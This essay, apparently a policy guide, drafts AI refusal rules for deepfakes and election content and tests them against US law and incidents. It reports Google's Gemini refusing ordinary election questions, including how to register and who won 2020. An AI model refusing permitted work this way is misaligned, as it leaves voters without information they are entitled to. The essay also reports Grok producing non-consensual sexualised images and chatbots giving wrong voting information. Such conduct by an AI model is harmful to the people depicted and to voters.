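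A declared value is harder to discredit with a single bad screenshot than a claim of neutrality, and the FTC's theory of deception also calls for disclosure. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits the constitution with a real contribution to transparency. He points out that Anthropic even admits to giving its own interests general precedence over those of users, though he thinks it could have disclosed more. However, a declared value gives hostile officials something to quote, and customers who dislike it have only a few comparable models to choose from.

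A developer can defend different rules in its policy on different grounds. It can claim that a rule against impersonation is neutral, because that claim is likely to remain credible when an opponent applies the rule. For a rule on hateful content, it can say that the company chose the list of protected traits and explain why. If a critic then objects that the list is a choice, the company and the critic can go on to debate whether it was a good one.

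## Write the rule for deepfakes

A rule on deepfakes needs both of the grounds that did best in the tests, consent and fraud. A developer writing in a hurry after an embarrassing news story might rely on neither and produce one line:

> No misleading images of politicians.

This protects senators but not nurses, and it leaves out cloned voices. It also makes the model judge what is "misleading", a word most people apply more readily to the other party's advertisements. A stronger draft takes more words:

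> The model declines to create or edit a realistic image, video or voice recording of a real, identifiable person without that person's consent if (a) it shows the person naked, in a sexual act, or stripped to underwear or swimwear, or (b) a reasonable viewer or listener would take it for a genuine recording of something the person said or did. A clear notice inside the work can exempt it from (b) but never from (a). The rule applies regardless of the person's office, party or opinions, and regardless of whether the fake flatters or damages them.

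### What each element does

Requiring a real, identifiable person keeps the rule from restricting fiction. Without that requirement, the model could not show an invented senator taking a bribe in a thriller, and the question of consent would make no sense because the senator doesn't exist. The requirement also excludes fakes that show no person, such as a photograph of burning ballots. California covers candidates, voting machines and ballots in one law, but images of machines and ballots belong under a rule about elections. The model should identify the person from the request, for example from a name, an uploaded photograph or a description that fits only one person, and not from a stored list of important people.

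Requiring realism excludes cartoons, puppets and oil paintings from the rule. Without that requirement, the rule would ban editorial cartoons. But the requirement also excludes a pornographic drawing of a colleague, which the developer has to deal with as harassment.

A consent element in the rule lets people use their own faces and voices. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress who had lost much of her voice to a neurological disease, addressed the House with a synthetic copy of it. A rule without that element would have stopped her. But a user can type "she's fine with it" whether or not it's true, so the developer needs some proof, such as a short recording in which the person agrees. If the product has no way to collect proof, the model should assume that nobody but the user has consented.

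The last element is that (a) or (b) must apply. Without it, the model would refuse every realistic picture of a person who had not agreed to it, much as OpenAI's image generator did before March 2025. Any minister could then block an unflattering scene by withholding permission. The rule needs both parts, because with only (b) the model would make a fake nude for anyone who added the word "fake", and with only (a) it would make the concession speech.

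### Six cases

The table applies both drafts to the same requests. "Split" means that honest reviewers with different politics would probably disagree.

| Request | Weak draft | Stronger draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a private person | Answer | Decline |
| Sexual image of an official, captioned as fake | Answer | Decline |
| Obvious satire: the president as a 50-foot toddler trampling the capital | Split | Answer |
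| Realistic video of a candidate confessing to bribery | Decline | Decline |
| Campaign video using a synthetic double of the candidate, with her proven consent | Split | Answer |
| Reconstruction of a closed meeting from its published transcript | Split | Answer with a notice in the picture, otherwise decline |

The weak draft gives a clear and correct result only for the fake confession. It permits the first sexual image because the victim is not a politician, and the second because the caption prevents anyone from being misled. In the other three cases, the result depends on how reviewers interpret "misleading". An admirer of the president could say that the toddler misrepresents his temperament, and historians could disagree about whether the reconstructed meeting gets the tone right. Under the stronger draft, reviewers consider only whether viewers would think they were watching a real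 recording, so they don't have to agree on what happened in the meeting.

The stronger draft has a weakness in that it doesn't require a notice on campaign videos made with the subject's consent. A candidate could agree to a fake clip of herself pulling a child out of a flood, and although her consent protects her, voters could still believe the clip is real. Her opponent would have to put a notice on a damaging clip of her, because she would never consent to it. The developer can fix most of this problem by putting the same visible notice on consented campaign videos. It should still avoid judging whether the flood clip represents her character fairly.

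The draft also restricts harmless images, which may seem fussy. A photorealistic picture of a candidate shaking hands at a county fair she never visited falls under (b), so the model should offer it as an illustration or with a notice. The rule treats pleasant and damaging fakes alike because a developer that allowed the first and refused the second would be protecting reputations, an approach a federal court has criticized.

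### The law on sexual fakes

Consent has strong support in law as a ground for restricting sexual images. US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish a sexual "digital forgery" online knowingly. For an adult victim, prosecutors must show that:

- the person is identifiable
- a reasonable viewer could not tell the fake from an authentic image
- the person did not consent to its publication
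- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it

The maximum sentence under the Take It Down Act is two years in prison. For images of minors, the Act replaces the consent and harm conditions with a required intent to humiliate, harass or arouse, and raises the maximum to three years. Consent to the creation of an image does not count as consent to its publication, and a refusal policy should make the same distinction. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in the Senate, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *President Trump signs Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes*.

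The Act supports the ground for refusing, but a developer can't simply adopt its text. The Act punishes publishing, and the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks its criminal penalties are aimed at people who post images. A model has to comply or refuse earlier, when there is no way to tell whether the user will publish the image or whom it will hurt. The public-concern condition is also hard to apply in advance. It keeps the Act from criminalizing the speech that American courts protect most strongly, but in a refusal policy it would invite users to argue that a fake nude of a governor is political commentary.

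#### Takedowns since May 2026

The Act also requires platforms that mainly host users' content to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This part took effect on 19 May 2026. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that a week earlier, the FTC's chairman had reminded more than a dozen companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. When enforcement began, the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The companies appeared to have no process for removal requests, and the FTC said they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The letters did not reflect a "formal determination"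 that anyone had broken the law.

Critics worry that people will use takedowns to remove lawful material, and the Act's text supports that worry. A request needs a signature, contact details and a brief statement of good faith. A platform isn't liable for wrongly removing a picture in good faith but risks a penalty for wrongly keeping one up, so the cheapest policy is to remove first. The public-concern condition appears only in the criminal part of the Act, so platforms handling requests have no explicit exception for newsworthy images. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he was "going to use that bill for myself too", saying that nobody was treated worse online.

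A developer that takes complaints about likenesses faces the same temptation. It should check that the person complaining is the person depicted, let the creator respond, and publish how many complaints come from officeholders.

#### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota went further than Congress by regulating the companies that make the software. Its 2026 law prohibits website operators, developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part absent from the original photograph, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Legislators passed it 197 to 1. Each violation can cost $500,000.

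xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, in a passage quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also thought the company had waited too long to claim an emergency. But he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) notes.

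On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law during xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether the judges doubted the ban's aim, its wording or something else.

Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI's challenge in August. So an administration that championed the federal law opposed a state law against the same kind of image. Broad agreement on the reason for a rule doesn't guarantee agreement on how far the rule should reach.

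One of xAI's arguments is useful for drafting part (a). In a passage reproduced by News From The States, the company says the ban would cover a joke picture of the president, the vice president and a cabinet secretary with bare chests, because the law counts the breast as an "intimate part". The stronger draft avoids this because its test is whether the person is naked or stripped to underwear or swimwear, so it allows a shirtless president in trousers but still blocks one in swimming trunks. The developer has to accept either a few harmless images refused or a few harmful ones produced, and refusing a beach joke does much less harm than producing a stripped photograph of someone's classmate.

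### Election fakes in court

Laws against political deepfakes have done worse than laws on intimate images. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that a law on intimate images is probably much easier to defend than California's election law, which covered protected political speech.

California passed two such laws in September 2024, after Musk shared a video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Christopher Kohls, a conservative video-maker, had labelled the video as parody. One of the laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" election fake sue whoever distributed it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025.

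Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay home in 2024. His objections were to how the state had written the law:

- It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in a result, and allowed fakes that helped a candidate or built confidence. He called this viewpoint discrimination.
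- Nobody can say reliably what harms a candidate. A fake clip of her calling for open borders might please her base and repel everyone else. The state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law.
- It treated candidates, broadcasters and websites more gently than ordinary speakers.
- Almost anyone could sue, including people the fake had not hurt.
- Satirists had to add a notice so large that in many cases it would fill the screen, which "would kill the joke".

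He suggested that a narrower law might survive, such as one limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or one that allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

A private developer doesn't have to satisfy the First Amendment, but this opinion is the closest thing to a hostile audit of a deepfake rule. Because of it, the stronger draft leaves out reputations and electoral prospects and treats flattering and damaging fakes alike. Part (b) would still probably fail if a state enacted it, because it covers political speech that the First Amendment protects and because people mistake satire for the real thing. A critic may say that the company is doing what a court forbade California to do. The developer can answer that a user it refuses faces no lawsuit, can add a notice and get the video, and can make the same joke with another tool.

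The ruling bars California from enforcing AB 2839, but only against the people who sued. The other law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block deceptive election fakes. The same court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what users post. California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer on 11 March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. MediaPost reports in *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* that the state wants the Ninth Circuit to restore AB 2655.

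Minnesota's 2023 election-deepfake law remains in force. According to AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, the law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media within 90 days before an election with intent to influence voters. No court has yet decided whether it is constitutional, because the challengers keep losing on other points. Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, and on 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit held that this was too long for an emergency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Kohls, who sued with her, lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him. The trial judge had reasoned that his labelled parodies would not fool a reasonable person, so the law did not cover them. Tampa Free Press' *Satire on Trial*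 reports that in March an advocacy group backed a request for the full court to rehear the case.

X Corp., Musk's social network, brought its own case and had a similar problem. In December 2025 a judge found that X had not shown the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). X amended its complaint, and the state has asked the court to dismiss that too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. A developer shouldn't cite the Minnesota law as proof that courts approve of such rules.

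### Sora 2 and the dead

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, with its own social app on 30 September 2025, and people downloaded the app a million times in under five days. OpenAI chose a strict consent rule for living people. A user recorded a short video to prove who they were, then decided who could put their likeness into clips. Users were not supposed to make clips of public figures who had not joined.

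The rule had an exception for historical figures, and users soon filled the app with clips of dead people. Some made crude clips of Martin Luther King Jr., and on 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him. OpenAI said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of a recently deceased public figure could ask it to block that person's likeness.

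The stronger draft would have allowed many of the King videos. They were insulting, but few viewers could have mistaken them for recordings from the 1960s. OpenAI acted on a different ground, respect for the family, which is risky to apply widely because a dictator's heirs could use it to block satire about him. A developer can apply part (a) to the dead without exception and rely on part (b) for convincing fakes, which mislead living viewers. If it also gives estates a veto, it should state how many years after a death the veto lasts and apply the same period to everyone.

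The actor Bryan Cranston complained because users had generated his voice and likeness when the app launched, though he had never opted in. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies announced that the company had strengthened its safeguards. The written rule already covered him, so OpenAI had to fix its enforcement rather than the wording.

### Grok's sexualised images

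In late December 2025 X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs posted on the network, and many asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office has cited, covers sexualised images of every kind, so it doesn't show how many were of real people who had not consented.

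The responses came quickly and from governments with little in common:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation of xAI |
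| 14 January | X says that Grok will no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for paying users either |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

The first change was poor because a paying customer can humiliate someone without their consent as easily as a free user can. The second was close to part (a). Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis, so a rule limited to nudity would have missed them. X also said it would block the creation of such images from scratch where they are illegal, which made protection depend on local law, although the woman's objection is the same everywhere. Reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks still obtained sexualised pictures of real people.

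By the end of July, xAI faced lawsuits in California and Arkansas over fake sexual images, and another from a British Labour MP, according to a court brief by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. xAI told the court in Minnesota that it would suspend features for users there to avoid fines.

### Satire and public figures

The stronger draft gives satirists two ways to portray a politician who would never consent. They can make the joke unmistakable, as with the giant toddler, or keep it realistic and add a notice. Reviewers do not judge whether the joke is funny or fair, or whether the user is a real satirist, because their answers would depend on their politics.

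Part (a) has no exemption for satire. In July 2025, the American comedy *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic synthetic video of Donald Trump walking naked through a desert. The scene was plainly political satire, but a model that followed the stronger draft would have refused to make it. An exemption would allow such work, but someone who wants to degrade a councillor he hates can also call his video satire, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. Comedians can still produce the scene by other means. A developer that chooses an exemption anyway should run the party swap on it, because reviewers may find nudity satirical when they dislike the politician.

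Some people think public figures should have to tolerate more than everyone else. Under the draft they already do, since most jokes, criticism and drama about real people concern the famous. They don't have to tolerate sexual fakes, because holding office is not consent to those. The draft gives public figures no extra protection, but they may get some in practice, because an image filter recognises a famous senator more easily than a first-time challenger. Treating every uploaded photograph of a real person the same way reduces that advantage for incumbents, and a tester can measure what remains by submitting the same request about an incumbent and a challenger.

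### Can a label replace refusal?

A label can often stop a deepfake from creating a false impression, and a labelled video gives the user much more than a refusal does. But a label can't prevent the harm from sexual images, because that harm doesn't depend on anyone being fooled.

Labels can be removed. Musk reposted the Harris video to his followers without Kohls's parody label, so millions of people may have seen the joke unlabeled. Within days of Sora 2's release, websites were offering to remove its moving watermark. A notice in a caption or description does not stay with the file when somebody downloads it. A notice inside the picture or spoken in the recording lasts longer, and hidden data can help platforms identify the file as synthetic.

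Experts also disagree about whether corrections work at all. In the California case, the state's expert argued that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for officials to counter. The challengers' expert pointed to user-written notes on X as a remedy already in use. Judge Mendez sided with the challengers because the state had the burden of proof, so the ruling doesn't settle whether corrections work. Ambarian (2026) reported in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* that on 17 September 2026 a judge also restricted enforcement of a Montana law requiring disclosures on deepfake campaign material.

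A developer has more freedom than a state to experiment with the size and form of a notice. It could put a small permanent mark in the corner of satire and drama, so that the mark doesn't spoil the joke. It could use a larger one for a realistic speech or confession by a candidate, where a viewer who misses the mark is most likely to be deceived. The size should depend on the format and never on who appears in the video. If the user asks the model to crop out the mark, the model should treat this as a request for the unlabelled version and decline.

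## Write the rule for election misinformation

A convincing fake video of a candidate falls under the deepfake rule, but most false election content is plain text. "Election misinformation" is a poor name for this content because it covers both a text message with the wrong polling date and an essay about fraud in postal voting. "Misinformation" has also become a partisan word. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, thought it notable that Anthropic still used it openly. In March 2026, Democratic senator Mark Warner had urged technology companies to do more against deceptive election content, while critics on the right were accusing AI companies of bias against conservatives.

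A developer can do without the word by sorting requests into four kinds:

| Kind of request | Example | Treatment | Ground for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting instructions | A text telling people to vote on Wednesday, when the election is on Tuesday | Answer questions from official records; decline to write false instructions | Accuracy about voting procedure |
| Impersonation | An email from the county clerk, written by somebody else | Decline, unless readers could see that it isn't genuine | Fraud |
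| Fake crowds | Three hundred comments from invented residents | Decline; help the user write one honest comment | Fraud |
| Disputed claims | A column arguing that fraud decided the 2020 election | Answer questions accurately; help the user argue openly | None |

To refuse a false voting instruction, the developer needs only the public record of the voting rules. For impersonation and fake crowds, it needs to know who is really speaking. Refusing the column is different because the company would have to decide a political dispute and then defend its decision to the losing side. A rule built on this division might read:

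> The model declines to write content that (a) gives voters false instructions to rely on about how, when or where to vote or who may vote; (b) is written as if from an election office, official, candidate or campaign, without permission and in a form that readers would take as genuine; or (c) is written as if from several invented people, to pass as independent public opinion. The model does not decline to write a political argument just because the argument seems wrong, but it does not invent evidence for one. The rule applies whichever party or candidate would benefit.

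The words "for them to rely on" allow jokes. The model can put the old joke "Our side votes on Tuesday, theirs on Wednesday" in a stand-up routine, but not on a graphic that looks like a notice from the election office.

The draft omits OpenAI's ban on discouraging people from voting, because boycotting an election is a political position. Opposition parties in many countries have called for boycotts, and an American on the left might want to write an essay telling friends to stay home in protest. Part (a) permits that essay as long as it doesn't give them the wrong election date.

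### Lies that American law protects

American courts protect false political speech much more strongly than false voting instructions. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Four of the six held that falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection. They feared that if the government could punish statements merely for being false, it could draw up a list of subjects on which false statements were punishable. The other two would have allowed a narrower law aimed at lies that cause a specific harm.

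The four justices did not question laws against fraud or against impersonating government officers. Their opinion therefore supports the reasoning behind part (b) of the draft and gives a developer a good reason to leave disputed claims out.

In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ban on "political" badges and clothing at polling stations because the state could not say consistently what the word covered. The state's lawyer had said that a shirt bearing the text of the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, would break the rule, but one bearing the First Amendment would not. A model enforcing a ban on "misleading political content" would have the same trouble as Minnesota's poll workers in deciding what counts as political.

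In a footnote to *Mansky*, the Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Court did not need the footnote to decide the case, so it does not bind lower courts, but it shows that the justices distinguished lies about voting procedure from lies about politics.

The case of Douglass Mackey shows how unsettled the criminal law remains. Mackey ran a popular far-right Twitter account, and shortly before the 2016 election he posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters to skip the queue and vote by text message, which nobody in the United States can do. Prosecutors said the number in the images received texts from at least 4,900 phone numbers, but they did not show how many of the senders then failed to vote.

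A jury convicted Mackey in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote, and a judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal, because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined an agreement. Other users had discussed the images in private groups, but prosecutors had not shown that he saw those messages.

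The appeals court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such posts, so a developer can't cite either Mackey's conviction or his acquittal as proof of whether lying about how to vote is legal. A rule that refused only unlawful content would not make clear whether the model should refuse to write such lies.

Mackey's defenders complained that prosecutors had not charged Kristina Wong, a comedian who told Trump supporters in 2016 that they could vote by text or on the Wednesday after Election Day. A prosecutor may have good reasons to treat a comedian's post differently from what looks like an organised effort, but a model doesn't have to make that distinction. Under part (a), it would decline to write either message in a form that voters might rely on, and could help with either joke in a form that they wouldn't rely on.

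### When the model misleads voters itself

A developer whose model refuses to write false voting instructions also has to stop it from giving them by accident. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that when experts tested several models in 2024, Meta's Llama 2 generated the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. Mackey had spread the same falsehood, and a voter who believed it would have lost her vote whether it came from him or the model.

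Models have improved since then, but they still make mistakes about voting. Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots using questions from popular Google searches. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

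About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

A system prompt or banner on a developer's own chat site does not affect products that other companies build directly on the model. Voters will use those products too, so the developer should test answers about voting both on its own site and through the API it sells.

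The study is less useful for judging political balance. It included questions based on attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races, and Gardner mentions no matching set about Republicans. The questions on voting logistics don't have this problem, because a registration deadline is the same for both parties.

Other tests produced different rates because they measured different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race for one Missouri address.

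OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply reliable voting data by then, so a good source helps only if the model uses it. For questions about voting, a developer should require the model to look up the current rule, name the office it came from, give the date and link to it. If the model can't find a current rule, it should say so and still give the link. The States United Democracy Center, an American group that works on elections, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

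### False senders and fake crowds

Part (b) applies even when the message is true. Suppose a volunteer wants to text voters their correct polling place and sign the message "Calder County Election Office", named after a fictional county. Voters who learn to trust such messages will also trust the next one, which may be wrong. The model should decline to add that signature but help the volunteer send the same facts under her own name. The rule still applies when the office is invented, because a nonexistent office can't give permission to use its name.

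Some imitations have a good purpose, such as a fake email that an election office uses to train its staff to spot fraud. The model can write one with "training example" in the text, and the office can run a realistic drill with its own security tools. This is less convenient for honest trainers, but the model can't distinguish them from people who falsely claim to be trainers.

Fake crowds are harder to define because anonymous speech has a long and respectable history. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her for leaving off her name, but in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court held that the state could not ban anonymous leaflets of this kind. Part (c) would allow her leaflets. A pen name hides who is speaking, but inventing three hundred residents also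 misleads a council about how many people agree.

The number of copies is a poor test of whether messages deceive voters about their source. A campaign can send the same signed letter to ten thousand voters without misleading any of them about who sent it, whereas messages from five invented neighbours can mislead a small town.

A model often can't identify a fake crowd from a single request. "Write twelve opinions about the mayor in different voices" might come from a novelist, a teacher or someone testing survey software. The model has stronger evidence if the user also asks for account names, a posting schedule or ways to hide that one person wrote everything. Otherwise, the developer has to find the operation by looking for linked accounts. The developer should apply the same threshold whichever party the accounts support.

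### Disputed political claims

The column about 2020 is the most awkward case because its conclusion is false. Courts repeatedly rejected claims that fraud had changed the result, and audits and recounts found no significant fraud. A developer might reasonably think its accuracy rule already covers the column.

But a rule has to cover more than one claim. If it covers only the 2020 election, it singles out a falsehood popular with one party and fails the party swap. If it covers every false claim about elections, the company must also judge columns arguing that voting machines stole Ohio for George W. Bush in 2004, that Russian posts decided the 2016 election, or that voter ID laws swing close races. Some of these claims are false, some exaggerate something true, and researchers still disagree about others. A user could also soften a claim to "fraud is more common than officials admit", and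 the company would have to decide whether that was false too.

Refusal is one of four ways the model can respond. It keeps the model from adding to a falsehood, but it also stops a teacher who wants a sample argument for students to take apart. Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model in their bias tests, and he doubts that a refusal in itself shows bias. He is right if the model refuses both sides, but a user who gets a refusal doesn't see whether the other side was refused too.

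The best response to a question is an accurate answer. If a user asks whether fraud changed the result, the model should answer no and explain how courts and auditors checked. That answer still depends on the developer's judgment of the evidence, and people who reject that judgment will complain. But the user can examine and dispute the reasons and sources in an answer, which a refusal doesn't provide. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks disinformation, scored models' handling of contested claims separately from their accuracy about voting procedures.

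Attribution helps while a dispute is unresolved. The model can report that a candidate alleges fraud, that the county denies it and that a judge will hear the case on Thursday. Once reviews have settled the dispute, attribution alone is evasive, and the model needs to state what the reviews found. In the 2024 test, Proof News reported that Claude called the allegations of fraud in Georgia "a complex political issue" and did not mention that several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's win.

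If the user wants to persuade readers, the model can help her argue in her own name. For the 2020 column, it could use real complaints about late rule changes and real prosecutions for illegal voting. It should not invent a witness, a statistic or a court ruling. Outside the column, it can add a short note that no court or audit found enough fraud to change the result, and she can decide whether to tell her readers. A user who wants to argue that Ohio was stolen in 2004 should get the same help and a similar note.

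This approach will leave some readers believing something false. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots persuade because they come up with factual claims and explain them clearly. A model that helps argue for a false conclusion will sometimes make it more believable than the user could have alone, even if every sentence in the column is true. The developer accepts this outcome to avoid deciding which political conclusions people may argue for. Somebody who thinks false beliefs about elections are dangerous enough could reasonably make the opposite choice, but would then have to say who decides which beliefs are false and how a losing party could appeal.

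The model should still decline to state as fact, without evidence, that an identifiable person committed a crime. In 2023 a jury ordered Rudy Giuliani, a lawyer for Trump, to pay about $148 million to two Georgia election workers he had falsely accused of fraud. This rule protects clerks of either party, and users can still argue that an election was unfair without inventing a crime by the person who counted the ballots.

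### Refusing every election question

A developer could avoid these distinctions by having its model answer no questions about elections. Google tried this with Gemini in March 2024, when it began restricting election answers in the United States and India "out of an abundance of caution", according to CNBC's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. TechCrunch noted that Google announced the limits just before India called its general election, and in the same month as the government's advisory on untested models. The advisory may have affected the timing, though Google told CNBC that the limits were part of its planned approach to elections.

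The rule was neutral on its face, since Gemini would not discuss either Biden or Trump, but it was very broad. CoinGeek found that Gemini evaded questions about how to register to vote, although the parties can agree on the facts about registration. After a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024, Gemini would not answer questions about that either, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. Google cited its election policy, but a user who had never heard of the policy could easily suspect that the company was suppressing the story.

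Silence about candidates can also deprive voters of more information about the challenger than about the incumbent, whom they usually know already. Language can make the impact more unequal. In the seven-chatbot test, the chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time when asked voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Google has since removed most of the limits in the United States. According to Bernard, Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, were answering election questions by June 2026. Google announced in September that it was adding official polling places, registration deadlines and live results to its AI products (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). It also prohibits content that misleads people about how, when and where to vote, which is close to part (a).

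The situation in Brazil is less clear. Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported in September that Gemini still sent Brazilians to the electoral court's website when they asked about candidates, parties or the election calendar. The newspaper quotes Google at length without naming a spokesperson or a document, so its account needs confirmation.

The remaining caution caused trouble a week before the US midterms. On 28 October 2026 users found that AI Mode would name Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections, but sent them to the Federal Election Commission's website for the winner in 2020. The Gemini app named Biden when Katz (2026) asked it the same day for *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*. Google blamed a "technical gap". According to Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, Google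 said that its systems check answers about recent elections against news reports or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. It also said that the 2022 Senate races had the same fault.

AI Mode also failed to say who won Senate races, which supports Google's explanation, because a company trying to please Trump would have had little reason to hide those results. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, suspected that the check had failed and that AI Mode fell back on telling people to look up the answer. But Google did not explain why AI Mode named Biden to people who connected through Canada or Taiwan. AI Mode was naming Biden in the United States again that evening, and nobody outside the company could verify the cause.

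Google could have caught this fault before a journalist did by asking who won each presidential election since 1960. The test takes a few minutes, and the one odd refusal would have stood out. A fallback that sends users elsewhere is neutral only if it fails equally often for both parties.

### When the official source may be captured

Part (a) relies on public records, and so does the model when it answers questions about voting. This works badly if a hostile government controls the records. In a mild example, Google Maps shows American users "Gulf of America" and "Lake America" (Lake Ontario) because Google follows the federal database of place names, and Trump had the names in it changed. Google can truthfully say that it applies the same rule to every name, but the president still decided what the map would show. Little harm follows because place names are conventions, but a wrong polling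 date from a single federal database would make people miss their chance to vote.

The government's own chatbot raises the same problem. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, which uses official sources to answer questions and runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Reporters soon found that its answers contradicted the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot said official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 result. The chatbot also said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions".

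*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers were inconsistent the next day. When Lotz asked at about 9.15 a.m., it replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". A colleague in Arkansas asked the same question and got the answer that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting Biden as the answer too.

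The evidence that the White House caused the change is weaker than the headline on Weissert's report suggests. The news agency AFP reported in the Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the question might be close to the model's limit for political topics, so that chance decided each answer. The two underlying models might also respond differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, accepted that chance could explain the change but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president wanted.

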